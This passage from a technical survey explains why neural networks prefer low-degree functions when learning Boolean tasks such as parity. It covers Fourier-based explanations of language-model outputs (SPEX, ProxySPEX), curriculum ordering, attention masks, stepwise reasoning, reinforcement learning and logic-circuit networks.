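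The other assumptions are also strong. Every hidden string must occur, the learner must know how many hidden bits there are, and it must find the optimal solution exactly. The theorem does not cover gradient descent. In the ten-bit experiments, a linear function could recover the hidden bits from an inner layer much more accurately when the network had been trained on 64 parities of those bits than when it had been trained on one.

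Recovering the hidden bits helps most when some inputs are missing from training. Suppose training includes only hidden strings with at most r bits equal to -1. As in the earlier results on length, the values on these strings determine any function of degree at most r in the hidden bits, so a learner that has recovered those bits can answer such tasks correctly on all strings. The paper proves that, if the task is sufficiently simpler in the hidden bits than in the observed ones, every lowest-degree fit to x itself has a mean squared error above 1, which is the error from always answering 0.

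The theorem depends on the architecture, because different networks build functions from different pieces. The paper represents this by measuring degree with another set of basic functions in place of the monomials. The theorem still holds if this change leaves the degree of every monomial the same, but otherwise it can fail. Suppose that, for some network, the first inner bit and its products with the second and third bits have degree 1, while the second and third bits alone have degree 2. Using w1, w2 and w3 as the inner bits then gives a lower degree than using the hidden bits themselves, because z2 = w1w2 and z3 = w1w3 now have degree 1 each.

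The researchers used the square activation function in their Boolean experiments because the low-degree preference and the recovery of the hidden bits were both very sensitive to the choice of activation. In a random features model, the square activation gives single bits no advantage over pairs, so the activation alone does not determine the outcome.

### Explaining a large model's output

Researchers also use low-degree expansions to explain how a large model responds to one particular prompt. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) treats each of the n words in a prompt as a bit, which is +1 if the word is left in the prompt and -1 if a placeholder replaces it. The function's value is a number that summarises the model's output, such as its score for a positive review. Each prompt defines its own function on the cube, and the monomials show how the effects of several words combine.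 In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, while the expansion identifies them as a pair.

A prompt of 100 words has 79 million monomials of at most five words, but SPEX finds the important ones with about 20,000 calls to the model. It sorts monomials into buckets using the same kind of hashing as the Walsh-Hadamard penalty, then identifies the dominant monomial in each bucket. Flipping the same set of bits in every input changes the sign of a bucket's sum if its dominant monomial contains an odd number of those bits. Flipping one bit at a time would identify the monomial in n rounds, but Kang and colleagues choose the sets using an error-correcting code, which identifies monomials of up to t bits in about t · log2 n rounds. For 1,000 words and t = 5, that is about 50 rounds instead of 1,000.

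On long prompts, the resulting expansions reproduced the models' outputs under random masking up to 20 per cent better than the one-word-at-a-time methods. Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate an error by GPT-4o mini. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92 per cent of the time. In the expansion, both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards that answer. This suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle.

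In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) expanded the outputs of models that classified film reviews or matched images to captions. When they removed one word or image patch from an important monomial, the smaller monomial was also important more than 80 per cent of the time on average. Nearly every important monomial could be built up one word or patch at a time through other important ones. These functions therefore resemble staircases, which have leap 1 and which gradient descent learns easily.

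Decision-tree ensembles also learn staircases well, so Butler and colleagues fitted one to the masked outputs and read the Fourier coefficients from the trees. This method matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls, and about 200 coefficients were enough. It worked poorly on a synthetic sum of ten random five-bit monomials, which had no smaller monomials for the trees to build on. SPEX can fail when a function has many important monomials.

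Butler and colleagues also used bits to represent attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Each bit switched one of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B on or off. Interactions between heads accounted for a larger share of the weight in the later layers. Choosing which heads to remove with the expansion preserved more of the model's accuracy on history questions than choosing them with a linear model.

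For the film reviews and image captions, the researchers ran SPEX until the expansion explained more than 90 per cent of the variance under random masking. Less than a tenth of the weight lies outside the monomials it found, which is good evidence that these functions are nearly low-degree. But a random mask hides about half the words. Suppose part of the output depends on ten particular words all being visible. Only about one mask in 1,024 shows all ten, so an expansion can omit this dependence and still explain most of the variance, even if those words are decisive for the original prompt.

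In another test, Butler and colleagues started from the unmasked input and hid the words, sentences or image patches that the expansion ranked as most influential. The output changed over 20 per cent more than when they used a linear model to choose what to hide.

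## Can the preference for low degree be changed?

A network that prefers low degree generalises incorrectly when the target has high-degree monomials that lower-degree ones can match on the training data. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the order of the training examples, the training loss, the attention mechanism, the form of the answers and the architecture. Most of these methods work by giving the network information about the target that the labelled examples lack.

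### Training on strings with few -1s first

In the 2024 paper that defined the minimum-degree interpolator, Abbe and colleagues also used the preference for low degree in their Degree-Curriculum algorithm. The algorithm sorts the training examples by how many bits equal -1 and trains on those with the fewest until the loss falls below a threshold. It then adds examples with more -1s and repeats the process until it uses the whole sample.

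If a stage allows at most r bits equal to -1, a network that prefers low degree should learn the only polynomial of degree at most r that fits, as in the earlier results on length. For the parity of three bits, the stages are:

| Most -1s allowed | Polynomial that fits |
|---|---|
| 1 | x1 + x2 + x3 - 2 |
| 2 | x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 - x1 - x2 - x3 + 1 |
| 3 | x1x2x3 |

At each stage the network only has to add one bit to monomials it has already learned. The parity has leap 3, but the ordering lets the network learn it as it would a staircase function, which has leap 1.

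Abbe and colleagues tested the algorithm on an MLP with four hidden layers, using the same sample and learning rate with and without the ordering. For the parity of 16 bits, they trained on inputs with at most 4, then 8, 12 and 16 bits equal to -1, and the MLP needed fewer examples than in normal training. For the parity of 30 bits, they raised the limit one bit at a time. The MLP learned this parity with the ordering but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples.

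The theory only partly explains this, because the examples were uniformly random, and random strings rarely have few -1s. Among 100,000 random 30-bit strings, fewer than one on average has at most three -1s, about 16 have at most five, and about 800 have at most eight. The first stages therefore had almost no examples, and 800 examples cannot determine the 8.7 million coefficients of a degree-8 polynomial. Abbe and colleagues expect the method to work better when the learner can request strings with few -1s.

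These tests had no unseen domain. The ordering made learning faster on the whole cube, but it does not help if strings with many -1s never occur, because training then stops at an early stage.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that training in two stages can reduce the number of training steps. Their data mixes a small share of strings that are mostly +1s with uniformly random strings. The first stage uses only the mostly +1 strings, and the second uses all the data.

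Like the randomly biased inputs described earlier, the mostly +1 strings reveal which bits matter. If their bits are independent with average μ, the covariance between a k-bit parity and one of its own bits is

μ^(k-1) - μ^(k+1),

which is about 0.037 for k = 5 and μ = 0.98. If only 1 per cent of the strings are mostly +1, random batches make the difference between relevant and irrelevant bits about a hundred times smaller. Training on those strings alone avoids this dilution.

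With the ordering, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time learns any parity of a fixed number of bits in about n steps. Without it, fully connected networks of similar size need at least about n² steps if the parity has six or more bits and only one string in n⁴ is mostly +1. For n = 100, that is one string in 100 million, and the theorem's sample size is then ten billion times the batch size. The lower bound also assumes noisy gradients, because nobody knows how to prove such bounds for plain stochastic gradient descent.

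The advantage also appeared under more ordinary conditions, when the researchers trained an MLP on 100-bit inputs in which the mostly +1 strings had one -1 on average. For the parity of five bits, the ordering saved the most examples when 1 per cent of the strings were mostly +1. At that share, the MLP trained with the ordering learned every parity they tried from 100,000 examples. When such strings were rare, training in random order needed a million examples, which is also enough when all strings are uniformly random. When half of the strings were mostly +1, training with the ordering took more steps than training in random order. Sorting 10 million strings took less than a second.

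The ordering helped less with some targets that had several monomials. It helped with x1x2x3x4x5 + x1x2x3x4x5x6/2, but when the second monomial was x6x7x8x9x10x11, it only sped up the learning of the first. It hardly helped with (x1x2 + x1x2x3x4x5x6)/2, probably because gradient descent finds x1x2 easily without it. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) defines a class of functions, called Hamming mixtures, that some curricula with a limited number of steps provably cannot learn.

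### Rewarding symmetry

Like the Walsh-Hadamard penalty, the symmetry regulariser of Abbe and colleagues (2024) is an extra term in the training loss. At each step it takes 256 random strings, rearranges the bits of every string in the same random order, and penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs before and after. The strings need no labels, and because they come from the whole cube, the term links the network's outputs on unseen inputs to its outputs on seen ones.

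They tried it on the earlier task with the sum of 15 three-bit products, where x1, x2 and x3 are never all -1 in training. The transformer recovered most of the coefficient on x1x2x3, and its mean squared error over the whole cube fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

The regulariser favours functions that stay the same under every reordering of the bits, but this target stays the same only when all bits shift along the string together, so even the correct function has a nonzero penalty. The penalty equals twice the function's total weight, minus twice the weight of its average over all reorderings. It is 29.0 for the target and 37.8 for the minimum-degree interpolator. The target's penalty is lower mainly because its total weight is 15, compared with 21 for the interpolator, so the term acts largely as a penalty on total weight. In other tasks the correct function could have the higher penalty, and a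 designer who does not know the target's symmetry cannot tell in advance whether it will.

### Attention masks

A transformer computes a score for each pair of positions and converts the scores into attention weights. Ma and colleagues add log σ(M) to the scores, where M is a trainable matrix and each entry of σ(M) lies between 0 and 1. This multiplies each unnormalised attention weight by the corresponding entry of σ(M), so an entry of 0.01 makes the weight a hundred times smaller.

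Ma and colleagues set the starting values of M by hand for each task and call the result a logical mask. For the parity of two bits, the mask favours attention between those two positions. For the majority of three bits, it favours attention spread evenly over the three. For the sum of 15 products, it favours the groups of three bits that form each product.

They compared it with two methods that encode the same pattern in the transformer's initial weights. The results are averages over five runs:

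| Task | Measure on unseen inputs | Standard transformer | Pattern in the initial weights (two methods) | Logical mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | Accuracy | 0% | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three | Accuracy | 60% | 64% and 70% | 100% |
| Sum of 15 products | Accuracy | 4% | 59% and 0.2% | 99% |
| Three weighted products | Mean squared error | 15.0 | 14.3 and 15.1 | 5.4 |

Initial weights helped much less because training soon erased the pattern. The scores depend on the content of the inputs, and the weights that produce them must also learn the task. The mask is a separate term that does not depend on the input, and training did not erase its pattern. Even the 59 per cent in the table was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 41 points between runs.

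The last task shows a limit of the method. Always answering 0 on the unseen half would give an error of 4.8, slightly lower than the error with the mask. If the network learned a mixture of the target and the minimum-degree interpolator, its leakage was about 0.47, which would make its output on the unseen half almost zero.

The mask encodes the designer's knowledge of which pair of bits interacts, out of the 105 pairs among 15 bits. The pair alone doesn't determine the function, because the wrong function x1 + x2 - 1 uses the same two bits. In experiments by Abbe and colleagues (2024), transformers stayed near that function even when the input contained almost no irrelevant bits. The mask therefore seems to do more than hide irrelevant bits.

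Masks also reduced the number of examples needed when the training examples came from the whole input space. A standard transformer trained on 4,000 of the million possible additions of two three-digit numbers got 1 per cent of new sums right, while one with a mask got 60 per cent. For multiplication with 30,000 examples, the figures were 7 and 78 per cent. These masks paired the digits that a person would combine when calculating by hand, so the designer had to know the method already.

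### Writing out partial results

A network can also avoid high degree by producing its answer in steps. For the parity of n bits, it can write x1, then x1x2, then x1x2x3, and so on. If the network can read its own earlier output, each step after the first multiplies the previous result by one new bit, which is a function of degree 2.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* uses hand-built transformers with low sharpness to compare computing the parity of n bits in steps with computing it directly. The quantity G, which limits the sharpness, is about 1,600 for a product of two bits and 1.1 million for the parity of 20 bits. With steps, the final answer is wrong only if some step is wrong, so the bound on the final error is the bound for one two-bit step multiplied by the number of steps, which grows linearly with n. Without steps, terms such as G appear in an exponent and grow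 at least in proportion to n, so the bound grows exponentially.

Both bounds are upper limits for an idealised learner, so the exponential bound does not prove that learning a long parity in one step must fail. The statistical query bound is better evidence for that, because it applies to any learner that relies on rough averages. In this comparison, the learner also gets more data when it uses steps, because each worked example contains n labels instead of one.

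How much a partial result helps depends on the task. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), most answers in a sequence are parities of three bits, one of which is the previous answer. Revealing the previous answer leaves a parity of two bits. Researchers conjecture that gradient descent needs about n^(k/2) samples to learn a k-bit parity when k is at least 2. If so, revealing the previous answer lowers the number of samples from about n^1.5 to n, or from 1,000 to 100 when n = 100, ignoring constant factors.

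Errors accumulate along the steps. If each step is wrong with probability η and later steps build on the mistake, the final answer after k steps is wrong with probability

(1 - (1 - 2η)^k)/2.

An error rate of 1 per cent per step makes 32 per cent of the final answers wrong after 50 steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out that a learner who sees only the final answers then faces the problem of learning parity with noise. The paper gives an algorithm that learns from the noisy steps with nearly the fewest possible examples.

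A network may need the steps only during training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers parities of a fixed share of the n input bits, and proves that without supervision on intermediate results, no iterative method with polynomially many samples and queries does better than guessing. The paper then trains a transformer to compute the parity of k bits, using intermediate results. The transformer has log2 k layers, or five for 32 bits, and is trained in stages, one per layer. With slightly more than n² examples per stage, it learns to compute the parity within its own layers, and its error shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

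### Rewarding the final answer

Worked steps are rare in most data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this case by training transformers from scratch on the parity of 50 bits. A share p of the training texts contained all the partial products, and the rest gave only the final answer. The networks first learned to predict the next symbol, as language models do.

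With p = 0.75 the models soon answered perfectly by writing out the steps, but with p = 0.25 they still did no better than chance after 12.8 million texts. In experiments on 25 bits, the shift between these outcomes came at about p = 1/3.

A short calculation explains that threshold. The networks learned the long answers quickly but could only guess in the short ones. A long answer always begins with x1, and a guessed short answer equals x1 half of the time. Of all answers that begin with x1, the share that are long is therefore

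p / (p + (1 - p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

A network that always writes the most likely next symbol continues after x1 only if this share exceeds one half, which requires p > 1/3. For p = 0.25 the share is 40 per cent, so the network stops after one bit, and that bit is no better than a guess.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning. The network generated several answers to each input, and training made those with a correct final bit more likely. Accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent after very few further examples, while the answers lengthened from one bit to 50.

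Long answers were nearly always right and short ones only half the time, so selecting correct answers doubles the odds of a long one. One round of retraining on correct answers would raise the share of long answers from 25 to 40 per cent, above the threshold. Starting from 1 per cent, passing the threshold would take six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this kind of growth for a simplified model that uses linear predictors and a reward that checks every step. The method succeeds in polynomial time unless the share of worked examples is exponentially small in n.

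In these experiments, reinforcement learning strengthened a procedure that the network had already learned. Switching to it too early sometimes made the answers longer without making them correct. Rewards also have no effect when every attempt succeeds. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports this for transformers that multiply sequences of 32 permutations. Networks that had already learned the steps perfectly always received the full reward, and further training left them unchanged.

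Rewarding each step separately makes learning easier. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a simple transformer can then learn all the steps of a k-bit parity in a single update. But this requires checking each partial result, which means knowing which bits the parity covers.

When only the final answer is rewarded, the mix of training examples matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a different task, finding the end of a chain of linked points. It proves that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain point by point if enough training examples start near its end. The transformer then also follows chains from more distant starting points that it never saw in training. Without these easy examples, the network barely changes even after exponentially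 long training. The easy examples play the same role as strings with few -1s in Degree-Curriculum, because the network can succeed on them before it has learned the whole procedure.

### Networks that are logic circuits

Some researchers restrict the network so that it can only compute logical formulas. In Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026), *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, the trainable parameters set the probabilities of different logic circuits. Each unit chooses two outputs of the previous layer and one of the 16 possible two-input gates, so every circuit drawn from the network is valid. With enough units, the network can represent any Boolean function. If the function depends on only about log n of its n input bits, the number of parameters grows in proportion to n.

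Ordinary MLPs of matched size completed partly known truth tables about as accurately, but only about 10 per cent of their hidden units took just two values over the whole cube. Li and colleagues guarantee that the network is a circuit, which makes it readable, but not that the circuit computes the right function.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, do bound the error on the whole truth table. Their method builds a circuit in stages:

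1. Estimate each bit's influence from pairs of training examples that differ only in that bit, and keep the few bits with the highest influence.
2. Find a short formula in those bits that fits the data, using Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic.
3. Combine the formula with the circuit so far by exclusive-or, and repeat on the remaining errors.

At the end, the method converts the circuit into a ReLU network that computes exactly the same function. With t stages, m examples and probability at least 1 - δ, the share of wrong answers over the whole truth table is at most a constant times

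√(t · (n + ln(t/δ)) / m).

The bound requires the errors left at each stage to depend on at most log2 n bits, which is six for n = 100. This excludes the parity of 50 bits. The method must also identify the influential bits correctly, which is hard for long inputs because strings that differ in one bit rarely occur together in a random sample. Two random strings differ only in a given bit with probability 1/2^n. For 32 bits, a sample needs about 93,000 examples to contain one such pair per bit on average, and for 100 bits it needs more than 10^15.

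In the experiments, the method was more accurate than MLPs of the same depth and width on several tasks with little data, and less accurate on others. It also finished on inputs so long that Espresso alone exceeded a three-hour limit.

The main theorem assumes the examples come uniformly from the whole cube, so it does not cover combinations that never occur in training. Espresso can fill in missing rows of the truth table with whichever values make the formula shorter. If the table for the exclusive-or of two bits lacks the row where both are true, the shortest formula that fits is OR, which the minimum-degree interpolator also gives.
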